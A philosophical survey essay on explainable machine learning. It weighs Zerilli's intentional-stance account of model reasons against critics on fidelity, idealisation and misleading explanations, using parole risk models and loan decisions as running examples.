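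The other merit is predictive accuracy. It may seem odd to require prediction when the decision is already in the past. Zerilli's answer is that we can judge a decision only if we know which factors were really at work, and that factors which were at work should let us predict the same result if events were replayed. He expresses the connection in the terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act so as to achieve an objective:

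f(objective, environment) = policy

f⁻¹(policy) = objective, environment

Here f is the process of choosing a policy (a rule for acting in each situation), not a trained model. An agent solves the top equation when it works out what to do, and an observer solves the bottom one when they infer from the agent's actions what it wanted and believed.

An explanation that predicts a network's outputs would not be enough if it weren't brief. Someone could run an exact copy of the network and predict all its outputs without having any idea why it produced them.

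Zerilli sets the required accuracy at "significantly better than chance", and adds that the reasons should predict a model's behaviour at least as well as officials' stated reasons predict theirs. This comparison is hard to apply because, as he admits, it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's reasons reflect their motives. Beating chance is also a weak requirement, since an explanation that gets 65 of 100 cases right, where a coin would get about 50, would still mislead people about a third of the time.

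### What a parole model believes and wants

For the third step, Zerilli has to say what a network's beliefs and goals could be. His example is a network described in Turgut Ozkan's 2017 doctoral thesis. It uses 80 facts about an offender to predict whether he will reoffend, and has three hidden layers, with 10, 40 and 4 units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and there is one output, the network has 1,364 weights.

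The 80 facts about the offender correspond to a chess computer's beliefs about where the pieces are. The network also has what Zerilli calls built-in beliefs, the generalisations it acquired in training and stores implicitly in its weights. He imagines, very crudely, that they include these:

- If the seriousness of the offence is above 8 (on a scale from 1 to 10) and the prisoner is over 21, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
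- If the prisoner's record contains more than a certain number of episodes, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner has behaved well, the risk is low. Otherwise it is high.

We can predict that the network will class a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of category 7 as low-risk, because all the rules give that answer. The offence is not serious enough for the rule about seriousness and age to make him high-risk, and he is too young for it anyway. The other rules class him as low-risk because his record is short and his behaviour is good.

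The prediction is easy because the rules agree. If the same prisoner had behaved badly, his conduct would make him high-risk while the other two rules made him low-risk, and the list gives no way to decide between them. A well-behaved 40-year-old with a category 9 offence raises the same problem. The three rules can give eight combinations of answers, and all three agree in only two. To predict the other six, an observer needs to know how the network weighs the considerations against each other, which is probably the hardest thing to extract from it.

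Rules like these give a critic grounds to question a decision. Reoffending generally becomes less likely with age, so a prisoner's lawyer could ask why being over 21 should ever count against the client. Zerilli gives the example of a tool that associates high risk with Hispanic heritage and with having a sibling who was convicted for union picketing. A prisoner who knew only about these associations could challenge the legality of the score.

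Zerilli cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid to show that a few beliefs can be enough for prediction. According to him, they found that two variables, the offender's age and number of previous convictions, were enough to predict a risk assessment tool's scores, although the tool used 137. But Dressel and Farid compared how well the tool and a two-variable formula predicted reoffending, and found them about equally accurate. This doesn't show that the formula predicts the tool's scores. If each is right about 65 of 100 offenders and they make their mistakes about different people, they disagree about 70 of the 100. The study gives good reason to doubt that predicting reoffending takes 137 variables, but it is weak evidence that two variables explain what the tool does.

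Goals are harder to attribute to a model than beliefs are. A thermostat's goal might be to keep a room at 22 degrees, and it acts to restore that temperature when something changes it. A parole model only reproduces the kind of response it learned in training, so its goal seems to be just to do what it does. Zerilli concedes that such goals are somewhat trivial, but he thinks they still help us predict what a system will do. If I believe that certain facts are associated with reoffending, you can't tell what I will do unless you also know that I sit on a parole board and want to assess prisoners accurately.

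### Where the beliefs come from

In the fourth step, Zerilli argues that existing methods already supply explanations of the right kind. A program might explain why a network classified a tumour as malignant by showing similar tumours from its training data. This in effect attributes to the network the belief that the tumour looks like others it believes to be malignant. Doctors often justify a treatment in the same way, by referring to earlier cases. Sensitivity analysis and saliency maps can show which features the network treats as strong evidence. His clearest case is an image classifier that, as LIME was used to show, told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow is not a property of wolves, so anyone who learns that the classifier relied on it can dismiss the classification as unjustified.

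Zerilli admits in a footnote that beliefs found in this way may hold only locally and may even contradict the beliefs that describe the network elsewhere. This weakens the link with prediction, because a rule that fits one prisoner and others very like him doesn't let anyone predict how the model will treat the rest. People often judge a decision by whether the decision-maker treated similar and different cases consistently. Zerilli also accepts that local methods do badly when many features contribute equally. A short list of features then predicts poorly, and a complete one is too long to use.

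Some philosophers doubt that every network has beliefs that a person could state. The inputs to a parole model have names such as "age", but an image network may rely on a complicated product of pixel values that no human language has a word for. We can approximate it in ordinary terms, such as "pointed ears", but we don't know whether the approximation captures what the network responds to. Zerilli could answer that the test is whether "pointed ears" predicts the output, and that his conditions rule out the explanation if it doesn't. His account would survive the objection, but there may be many networks it doesn't apply to.

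Zerilli also allows that an explanation without the language of belief can be just as effective if it is brief and predicts well. This makes it unclear how much the intentional stance adds. "The classifier counts snow as evidence of a wolf" is as brief and as predictive as "the classifier believes that snow indicates a wolf". The comparison with human officials may explain why we should be content with reasons, but the usefulness of the reasons doesn't seem to depend on treating the model as an agent.

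### When Zerilli thinks reasons are not enough

Zerilli accepts that some cases call for an explanation from the design stance, including those involving very simple systems, which may do nothing that resembles making a decision. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that the simpler a system is, the deeper the explanation we should expect. Awkwardly, a bank that replaced a short list of rules with a deep network would then owe its applicants a shallower explanation of the same refusals. Zerilli offers a milder reading, on which giving a simple system's reasons already explains nearly everything about how it works. Applicants would still get a shallower explanation after the bank changed its model, but only because they could not follow a deep explanation of the new one.

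He also says that engineers may need a detailed understanding of a system to repair a malfunction. Critics of his view argue that people may need this understanding even to judge the system. In 2018 an automatic control system pushed down the nose of a Boeing 737 Max, which crashed and killed 189 people. From the intentional stance, the system believed that the nose was too high and wanted to lower it. This brief explanation would have predicted what the system did, but it omits that the belief came from a single faulty sensor and that the designers had let the system depend on one sensor. An investigator who knows only a system's reasons may therefore be unable to tell that it has malfunctioned. The control system was not built with machine learning, but the same point applies to systems that are.

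Correlations that nobody can interpret are a different kind of limit. The pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, but people could explain that correlation by the extra treatment that asthmatic patients received. If the records left out that treatment, however, reviewers could not have found the explanation by studying the model without also knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

Sometimes nobody can explain why a model's reason predicts the outcome. Suppose a parole model gave lower scores to prisoners born in the spring, and the pattern held in new data. A reviewer would know the model's reason but not whether it was a good one. Zerilli says that even a rich explanation of the system may not help here, and that it would be rash to dismiss the finding just because it is counterintuitive. He does not say how the reviewer should decide. In medicine, a trial could show whether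 acting on such a correlation helps patients. A prisoner is in a worse position because he can't contest a reason that nobody understands, and a parole board might reasonably refuse to use the reason on that ground alone.

The last limit concerns proxies, features that stand in for others. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both correlated with race in its data, but does not use race itself. An explanation that gave race as the reason for a high score would be partly misleading. Zerilli still thinks it would be valuable if it predicted the scores, because it would draw attention to the correlation. He rejects the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's charge that such explanations mislead because they lack perfect fidelity to the model.

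### When different reasons predict equally well

The error could also run in the other direction. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, imagines a model that relies on ethnicity while its explanation gives age as the reason. To illustrate, suppose there are 100 prisoners, 50 from each of two ethnic groups. The model gives a high score to everyone in group A and a low score to everyone in group B. 45 prisoners in group A are under 25, compared with 5 in group B. The explanation "high risk because he is under 25" then predicts the score correctly for 90 of the 100 prisoners, even though the model relies on ethnicity.

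This explanation is brief, has the right form, and does far better than chance. A reviewer might well accept youth as relevant to reoffending and approve a score that was in fact based on ethnicity. The explanation would have led her to the wrong verdict on the question Zerilli wants it to answer. Ethnicity predicts all 100 scores, so a stricter standard of accuracy would favour the true reason here. But if everyone in group A were under 25 and everyone in group B were 25 or older, age and ethnicity would predict the scores equally well.

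A reviewer with access to the model could still tell them apart. She could re-enter a young prisoner's details with only his ethnicity changed and see that the score falls. Zerilli could adopt this test, since he wants explanations to predict how the model responds to new inputs, and the local methods he recommends vary one feature while holding the others constant. If an explanation has to predict what happens to altered inputs as well as ordinary ones, the explanation "because he is under 25" fails. An explanation that passes can still leave out the 1,364 weights, but it has to identify correctly which inputs the score depends on, which makes it more faithful to the model than Zerilli's thesis suggests it needs to be.

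A set of reasons could also predict perfectly and still be the wrong one. Many combinations of an objective and a view of the environment lead to the same policy, although Zerilli writes f⁻¹ as though each policy led back to only one. An official who refuses parole to every prisoner from a certain district may believe they are dangerous and want to protect the public, or he may know they are harmless and want to punish the district. Nobody could tell which from the refusals alone.

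For a supervised model, Zerilli fixes the goal in advance. He assumes that the model has no ulterior motives and cannot deceive, so it simply acts on its beliefs. This removes much of the ambiguity about the model, but not about the people who built it. They might have chosen an input such as postcode because they expected it to exclude one ethnic group. Their reason matters to anyone judging the decision, but predicting the model's outputs could not reveal it.

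### Is there a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and two other colleagues had defended the comparison with human beings at greater length in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018). They argue that regulators who want to inspect a network's inner workings are asking for something that no judge or loan officer provides. They cite a British parliamentary committee's proposal that, where a system could substantially affect someone's life, its use might have to wait until it could fully explain its decisions. They think this could keep the most capable systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

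They support the comparison with evidence that people often don't know why they decided as they did. Loan officers may be swayed in the first few seconds by how well an applicant is dressed. Judges sometimes settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent to support it. Prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors. Appeal courts, meanwhile, are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of which witnesses were credible. Young (2022) reports research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

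To show what a company could offer instead, Zerilli and colleagues reproduce some explanations that an earlier study devised for car insurance. In one, a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. Another uses plus or minus signs to show how strongly each factor affected her predicted chance of an accident. These resemble the counterfactuals and attributions that existing methods produce.

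They also answer several arguments for holding machines to a higher standard than people. One is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, whoever or whatever decides. This seems right, but supreme courts publish long, detailed reasons. If a widely used credit model should meet that standard, an explanation made up of a few plus and minus signs will not be enough.

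Another argument is that committees make human decisions more transparent, because members have to justify their views to each other. In reply, Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies". They acknowledge that a queue is not a public committee. The result is also a problem for their own position, because if people are satisfied by reasons with no content, an explanation in the familiar form may reassure a refused applicant without helping her to judge the refusal.

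Zerilli and colleagues would accept a double standard if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They see no similar case for a double standard on transparency, since to their knowledge nobody had argued that algorithms could be made more transparent than human beings. But there is such a case, because models are so easy to test. A bank can rerun its model with one entry altered, but it can't have a loan officer reconsider an application with no memory of having seen it. If we think every decision should be as transparent as reasonable effort can make it, we will expect more transparency from models than from people while applying the same principle to both.

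This argument supports asking more searching questions about a model's behaviour. It doesn't by itself show that anyone needs to see the model's internal workings, so Zerilli could accept most of it. Lawyers may also have their own reasons to keep the human standard. A post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, argues that an authority which uses AI should explain its decisions as it always has, so that it remains fully responsible and citizens can question it in ordinary language.

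### Do people live up to the reasons they give?

Peters accepts that people often don't know the causes of their decisions but denies that this makes them as opaque as machines. When people give a reason, they commit themselves to it. A recruiter who rejects one candidate for lack of experience will face criticism if she hires an equally inexperienced one the next day, so she has a motive to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave. Philosophers call this *mindshaping*. A program such as LIME has no comparable effect on the model it explains. If it gives age as the reason for a decision that the model based on ethnicity, the model will go on using ethnicity until a programmer notices.

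Zerilli draws partly on experiments that others have used to show that people know little about themselves. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They secretly switched the pictures and asked participants to explain their choice. Most did not notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. But when they saw the same pair again later, they tended to choose the face they had defended. In a similar experiment about political opinions, the change in participants' views persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

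These results support the claim that giving a reason can change what people do afterwards, but that change is less useful to the person who asked for the explanation. If a recruiter rejects an applicant because of her accent but tells her it was for lack of experience, the explanation is false. Judging everyone by experience from then on would benefit later applicants, but the recruiter would still have misled her about her own case.

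Peters also notes that people are rarely accused of inconsistency, and infers that they usually act consistently with the reasons they give. But a refused applicant seldom sees how the bank treated anyone else, so complaints may be rare only because applicants can't compare decisions. Peters acknowledges that he knows of no study testing whether people's explanations of their decisions predict better than explanations of models do.

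Peters is more persuasive about a risk in Zerilli's proposal. People have learned to trust reasons partly because they can expect whoever gives them to stand by them. If a bank presents a model's output as reasons, its customers may assume a commitment that doesn't exist. The bank could make that commitment itself by promising to correct the model whenever it departs from the stated reasons. Peters thinks that forcing a model to follow its explanation would sacrifice the accuracy people adopted it for, but this wouldn't always happen. For example, the bank could remove postcodes from the inputs without turning a network into a short list of rules.

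Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but argues that they should still meet a higher standard. He is concerned with how safe the hidden part is. Human thought processes are opaque, but they evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so we have a fair idea of the mistakes they lead to. Models learn from very different data for very different purposes. They may discriminate in ways that no human has thought of, and their plausible explanations may help hide this.

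A network with fixed weights is steadier than a person in one respect, because it usually gives the same output for the same input. Hill's argument applies to unfamiliar inputs and to new models, where experience with people is a poor guide. But giving more reasons for individual decisions would not necessarily meet his concern, because a new form of discrimination might be invisible in each case and show up only when somebody tested the model on thousands of cases.

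### Explaining the design or the mechanism instead

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, gives the example of Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Most explanation methods would show her which facts in her CV counted against her. Kasirzadeh points out that the result also depended on the training data, the learning method, and how the company turned a person into a list of measurements. Nora might learn that she was rejected for changing jobs too often and still want to know why anyone should trust a model that rejects people for that. To answer her, the company would have to defend its design choices.

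Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, also prefer Dennett's design stance. They argue that interpretable explanations of single decisions oversimplify a model and may mislead the public about it. They want organisations to explain a model as something people made for particular goals. This would help with goals, where Zerilli's account is weakest. The goal we attribute to a parole model is trivial, but the parole authority's goals are not. The authority may, for example, have trained the model to predict arrests because its records contain no direct measure of offending. A prisoner from a heavily policed district has good reason to want to know that, and he would not learn it from the model's beliefs about his age and conduct.

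A mechanistic explanation describes the parts inside a system and how they work together to produce its behaviour. Halina (2023), in *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, argues that understanding a model's inner workings helps in many cases where scientists use the model to explain something, and that neither the intentional nor the mechanistic approach suits every case. A biologist who wants to know how a disease develops has little use for a model's "beliefs" if they don't correspond to anything in the model or the patient.

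A parole board has less need to know the mechanism, because it can often test whether a score depends on ethnicity by changing the inputs. It would need to look inside the model if it didn't know which changes to try. Suppose a network combines a prisoner's postcode, first language and school into an internal signal that closely tracks ethnicity. Changing any one of these inputs might barely affect the score, and ethnicity itself might not be an input. An engineer who found the signal could tell the board to change all three together.

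## Must an explanation of a prediction be true to the model?

A parole board can judge a risk score without seeing the 1,364 weights behind it, but it will misjudge the score if it is told that the score depends on age when it depends on ethnicity. Some of the explanation therefore has to be true to the model. Philosophers disagree about how much, because more complete explanations are usually harder to use.

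Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) state in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that a full specification of a model and its training data might completely explain a decision, but no human could comprehend it. An account that people can understand has to leave things out, so it is only approximately correct. Räz (2024) similarly writes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that people must be able to grasp an explanation and that it must rest on facts. An account that falls too far short in either respect is no longer an explanation. To make an account graspable, scientists usually distort some facts on purpose, which philosophers call idealisation, and this makes the account less true.

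### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin (2018) concludes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when a lot is at stake, people should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones. In a passage that Páez quotes, she argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.

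The argument is convincing for a surrogate that imitates a model everywhere. If engineers find a short list of rules that gives the same output as a network for every possible input, they can run the list and delete the network. They would have a reason to keep the network only if the list sometimes gave a different output.

But an explanation can leave something out without getting anything wrong. The bank that scores applicants with f = 2a + b + 3ab and lends at a score of 4 or more can tell an applicant with neither income nor collateral that she would have got the loan if she had had both. This is true, though it describes only a small part of the model. Rudin's argument therefore applies only when someone uses a simpler model as a stand-in for the original, or when too many features matter for a short true statement to cover them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the second problem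 when they introduced LIME. They wrote that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, it isn't reasonable to expect a user to understand it, even if the user can see all the weights.

It can be unclear what would make a feature attribution true. Mattioli and colleagues classify methods by whether they assume that an explanation exists independently of anyone's point of view. They think the gradient method assumes this, while integrated gradients explain an input only relative to a reference point, or baseline. Without its baseline, the applicant's attribution of −3.5 for income is neither true nor false, and she couldn't check it.

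Rudin's practical advice may be right even where her argument about explanations goes too far. Räz agrees that people should prefer an interpretable model if it predicts as well as an opaque one, and cites research from 2021 suggesting that it often can for data in tables, such as a bank's records. Where the interpretable model predicts worse, he thinks it loses truth in another way, because it captures less of the world. Replacing the network may also not remove the original dilemma. Mattioli and colleagues think a complete explanation of an accurate interpretable model would usually still be too much for a person to understand.

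### Can a model be too complex to explain?

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, in *What is Interpretability?* (2021), argue that complexity never makes anything unexplainable. They rely partly on the philosopher Carl Hempel's account, in which scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. If we replace one of the laws with many detailed laws that together entail it, the deduction becomes longer and harder to follow. But it is still a deduction, so Erasmus and colleagues think it is still an explanation.

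Erasmus and colleagues treat a network in the same way, with its weights and connections as the laws and the pixel values as the particular facts. If we add the rule that the network returns the most probable class, the label "cat" follows. They argue that networks can also be explained under three other accounts, which appeal to statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms.

On this view, Bob's unreadable printout did explain to Alice why the network labelled the photograph "cat", but she lacked an *interpretation*, which Erasmus and colleagues define as making one explanation more understandable by relating it to another. Beisbart and Räz find this use of the words rather stipulative. Computer scientists who work on interpretability usually want to understand a model, not to interpret an explanation they already have.

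Páez replies that the claim of Erasmus and colleagues is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever produced the prediction, known or unknown, then every prediction has one and the claim is trivial. If an explanation must be a true description that somebody can give, he thinks deep networks don't have one, so the claim is false. His argument that nobody can verify the weights is weak. He also objects that the laws in Hempel's account must be general, while a list of weights is only a collection of statements about particular numbers.

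Yet earlier in the same chapter, Páez compares a trained model to a law of nature because it covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. That comparison seems closer to the truth. The statement "For every input x, the output is f(x)" is general, and it determines what the bank would have decided about people who never applied.

Páez is more convincing about statistical laws. Knowing that a network very probably labels cats correctly doesn't tell us how it reached a particular label. Erasmus and colleagues instead use the statistical account to explain the network's accuracy rate, which doesn't help an applicant who asks why they were refused.

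Erasmus and colleagues therefore seem right that a complete and true derivation of the output exists, but having it doesn't help Alice. She needs a second, simpler account, and the dispute is about whether that account must also be true. Páez points out that Erasmus and colleagues require explanations to be true. Surrogate models, the obvious candidates for the second account, don't meet this requirement.

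### Understanding as successful use

Páez would stop trying to define "explanation" for machine learning and instead ask whether a method helps people understand the system. People show that they understand it by using it successfully. They can work out what would happen if something changed, and perhaps repair, improve, profit from or game the system. Researchers can test these abilities without guessing what anyone is thinking. Páez prefers surrogates of the whole model to explanations of single outputs, partly because he thinks that understanding one decision requires some understanding of the model. He thinks a surrogate need only be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

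Success at one task is compatible with a serious mistake, however. Suppose an applicant believes that the bank awards three points for a high income and three for collateral:

| Income | Collateral | Actual score | Score she expects | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | refused |
| Yes | No | 2 | 3 | refused |
| No | Yes | 1 | 3 | refused |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | 6 | granted |

She predicts every decision correctly and knows how to get a loan. But if the bank lowers the pass mark from 4 to 3, she will expect a high income alone to be enough, and the bank will refuse her.

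Páez could reasonably answer that understanding comes in degrees and that the new pass mark shows the limits of hers. But this answer makes truth matter again. Her formula failed because it misdescribed the model, and the more varied the questions we ask her, the fewer such errors it can contain if she is to answer them correctly.

Páez's argument for giving up the truth requirement also works less well for models than for nature. He borrows much of his account from the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who keep the requirement. He objects that many claims about what would have happened cannot be verified. Nobody can rerun the twentieth century without factories to check a claim about the climate, but the bank can enter a different income and see what its model predicts.

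One of Páez's examples supports Rudin's view better than his own. In 2015 Benjamin Letham, Rudin and two colleagues published short lists of if-then rules for predicting strokes. Páez presents them as a simple surrogate that helps people understand. By his own description, though, the researchers derived the rules from the data, and the lists predicted about as well as one standard opaque method and not much worse than random forests. Doctors could use such a list instead of an opaque model, so they would not need to explain one.

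### Simplified accounts as idealisations

Other critics say that post hoc methods produce rationalisations. Boris Babic and colleagues, writing about health care in 2021, warned that the reasons these methods supply need not be the ones behind a prediction, and that they leave people with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out what he considers the best version of this objection:

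1. The explaining model computes a different function from the original.
2. It does not always agree with the original.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher grants that the two models differ, sometimes in their predictions, but argues that this does not prevent understanding, because scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. It falsely treats molecules as if they never interact, and a more accurate equation is available. Students who learn the law still understand gases better than they did before.

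His other example departs further from reality. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. To explain how this sharing could evolve, biologists model it as a repeated game in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. They assume an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. These assumptions remove accidents of inheritance and survival that would otherwise hide the advantage of sharing.

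Fleisher lists three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation. It simplifies the model. It flags a factor as unimportant, for instance by setting its effect to zero when that is obviously false. Or it helps people focus on one causal pattern by suppressing others. He finds all three in LIME. It fits a simple linear formula, greys out the parts of a photograph that made no important difference, and concentrates on small changes to the input, although larger ones might also alter the output.

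These signs are not proof, and Fleisher accepts that a bad model can be simple too. He says that people should judge explaining models as they judge scientific ones, by how well they fit the evidence and predict. He admits that current methods often lack this support, since they disagree with one another and some can be manipulated, but he claims that nothing in principle prevents them from providing understanding.

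But flagging and focusing require readers to interpret an omission in opposite ways. The gas law leaves out interactions between molecules because they make almost no difference at low pressure. The bat model leaves out sexual reproduction because it does make a difference, which would obscure the pattern of interest. Physicists and biologists know which kind of omission they are looking at, but someone reading LIME's output may not. If LIME omits our applicant's lack of collateral because it is limited to one feature, she could easily conclude that collateral doesn't matter.

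Fleisher also tolerates only some falsehoods. The formula that LIME fits may misrepresent how the network calculates, but he insists that the reason given to the person affected be true. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was too low, her income must really have driven the decision. Otherwise the bank has failed to respect her right to an explanation.

### True explanations and looser understanding

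Beisbart and Räz suggest requiring truth of explanations but not of understanding. An engineer could then use a false linear formula to get a sense of how a network behaves, as a student uses the gas law, but any explanation the bank gave a customer would have to be true. The false formula can still help the engineer find a true explanation. If LIME's formula suggests that the postcode mattered to a refusal, the engineer can enter a different postcode. If the model then approves the loan, "You would have been approved at another address" is true. That statement also seems closer than the formula to what the EU Court of Justice requires.

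Páez mentions a more moderate view, on which the central beliefs behind someone's understanding must be true but the peripheral ones need not be. For a refused applicant, the central beliefs would presumably include those about which facts about her made a difference. Beliefs about the network's arithmetic could be peripheral.

Strevens thinks that understanding why something happened requires a correct explanation. The postcode example need not conflict with his view, since the engineer ends up with a true statement about what the decision depended on. A harder problem for Beisbart and Räz's proposal is that true explanations can also mislead, as the biased bank's answer about Alice's finances did.

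### When a simplification deceives

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to tell a successful idealisation from a deceptive one. She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. The assumption put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed it. Both models contain falsehoods, but those in the gas law hardly affect the answer, while the one in the Dutch model distorted the comparison between roads and farms that people used it to make.

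Sullivan takes her working standard from Strevens, who holds that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. Physicists can check that the gas law meets it. They add increasingly accurate corrections for the interactions between molecules and find that, at low pressure, the corrections hardly change the result. She proposes several ways of making a similar check on g, an explanation of a model f:

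| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Map | g(x) = f(x) for every input x |
| Elimination | f gives the same output after we remove any of the features that g treats as irrelevant |
| Probability | One of the other rules holds with a probability above a chosen threshold |

The map rule compares only outputs. The applicant who believed that income and collateral were worth three points each would satisfy it for every decision, though she was wrong about the scores. LIME and SHAP don't satisfy even this rule. Sullivan cites a 2019 study in which the best method's agreement with the original model only approached 85%, and LIME's was often lower.

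Elimination tests the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant. Suppose the bank cites only our applicant's low income to explain why it refused her. To remove collateral, we try both of its values, and the bank refuses her each time, so the explanation passes. "You had no collateral" also passes, because the bank refuses her whether her income is low or high. As with anchors, she can't learn from either explanation that she needs both a high income and collateral to get the loan.

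Sullivan says she knows of no experiment that tests elimination. But anchors nearly include such a test, because an anchor's precision measures how often the prediction stays the same when the other features change. Sullivan's conclusion that LIME and SHAP fail as idealisations therefore doesn't apply to every local method. As she acknowledges, the conclusion also depends on treating LIME and SHAP as attempts to meet Strevens's standard.

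Sullivan extends the criticism to counterfactual explanations. The software has to select a few counterfactuals from a great many, and the selection can mislead even if, as defenders sometimes say, counterfactuals cannot be false because they come from running the model itself. For example, if race made the biggest difference to a bank's refusal, a list of changes within the applicant's power will leave race out. Sullivan thinks the bank can legitimately offer this list as advice if it makes clear that the list is nothing more, but that offering it as the reason for the decision is deceptive.

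Advice must also be accurate about the world outside the model, where changing one feature often changes others. Sullivan cites a survey that found most methods for generating such advice aren't designed to represent these causal connections.

One remedy she considers is to use several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond because each accounts for something the other doesn't. Somebody would then have to decide how to weigh conflicting results. Several explanations at once can also confuse people, so she thinks this remedy may be better for engineers auditing a model than for applicants.

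### Do users know where the simplification fails?

The gas law works well partly because the people who use it generally know enough physics to see where it is false. Many people who receive explanations from LIME or SHAP know very little about machine learning, so they are unlikely to realise that LIME's slopes depend on the kernel width, or that SHAP values depend on the comparison population. Fleisher notes that LIME alerts its user when it can't find a reasonably faithful formula. But that user is likely to be an engineer, and the applicant will learn of the problem only if somebody tells her.

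Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people seem unaware of the limits of explanations and generalise too far from the facts they contain. People who credited an explanation with information it didn't give were also overconfident, and people were more likely to make this mistake with the explanations that were easiest to comprehend. This is awkward for Watson and Floridi, who reward simplicity, and for Zerilli, who values brevity. But Watson and Floridi also test whether Alice can predict what Bob's model would answer, which should catch some misreadings that a survey asking only whether she found the explanation clear would miss.

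Masters, Gallagher and colleagues also warn that people trust explanations too much, which leaves them vulnerable to deceptive ones that follow the field's best practice. Explanations can also mislead without anyone intending it. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, attributes misleading explanations to technical limitations, human biases and organisational priorities, as well as to malice.

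Räz points out that a simplified explanation misleads a layperson who doesn't know where it departs from the model, but that listing every departure may bring back the overload that the simplification was meant to prevent. He suggests that an expert could explain the gaps that matter for a particular person's goals, though this takes much more work than sending everyone the same simplified account. In easy cases, the bank could explain some of these gaps in a sentence. For example, it could prevent our applicant's worst misunderstanding by telling her that a higher income alone would not have changed the decision.

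### How much falsehood Watson and Floridi and Zerilli allow

Watson and Floridi, like Zerilli, start with the explanation of a single output but judge it partly by how well it lets people predict the model's outputs for other inputs. This standard is close to Páez's idea of understanding as successful use. It also limits how false an explanation can be, since a false one will usually lead to wrong predictions for some inputs.

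In the explanation game, Bob tells Alice the error rate of his simple model. This is more than most applicants learn, but it shows only how often the simple model is wrong. Suppose Bob's model says that the biased bank approves the wealthy. It is then wrong only about poor white applicants whom the bank approved, and Alice would learn far more from knowing this than from the percentage. She could find it out by asking Bob about such an applicant and having him check the answer against f, but she would have to think of the question.

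Zerilli allows more falsehood, since he would accept "race" as a partly misleading reason for a score that the model based on other features. Fleisher's condition on justification seems to rule this out, because race did not affect the score, which would stay the same if only the prisoner's race changed.

If networks don't really have beliefs, saying that a model believes something may itself be an idealisation. An engineer can treat it as a convenient fiction, like a physicist's assumption that molecules never interact. But a customer may take it literally and, as Peters fears, expect the model to stand by its reasons as a person would.

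### Is it clear what we want to understand?

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024, in English 2026) doubts that the demand to understand a black box is clear. French schoolteachers ask their pupils the question in the title, but a pupil who could answer it would already have understood something. Demichelis thinks we are in the same embarrassing position with neural networks.

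The argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people learn what words mean from how others use them in particular situations. He argued that no rule could fully determine how to apply a word, because people would need another rule to apply that one, and so on without end. Engineers couldn't write down rules for tasks such as recognising a cat, so they turned to deep learning and trained networks on examples. Demichelis concludes that it is nonsense to ask for the rule by which a network calls something a cat, and that we can hope only for partial interpretations. Demichelis still thinks it would be unacceptable not to attempt them, because these systems can cause discrimination.

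Demichelis also compares a network to a linguist imagined by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The linguist sees a speaker of an unknown language point at a rabbit and say "gavagai", which could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Similarly, if every wolf in a network's training pictures appears in snow, the pictures don't establish which part of them the label "wolf" refers to.

*Black Boxes, Beetles and Beasts*, a 2025 book chapter, describes a class of AI systems for which some why-questions have no available answer, and gives reasons for followers of Wittgenstein to be "intensely relaxed" about them.

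Wittgenstein's regress concerns what makes it correct to apply a word. Whether a classifier relied on snow is a different question, which engineers can answer by showing it an image of the same animal on grass. Demichelis extends the argument to single neurons and claims it makes no sense to ask how one influenced a decision. But engineers can change a neuron's output, run the rest of the network and see whether the decision changes. Demichelis also reserves the word "explainability" for accounts that are completely unambiguous, as in mathematics. The network's arithmetic already meets that standard, and the ambiguity arises when we describe the arithmetic with words such as "ears".

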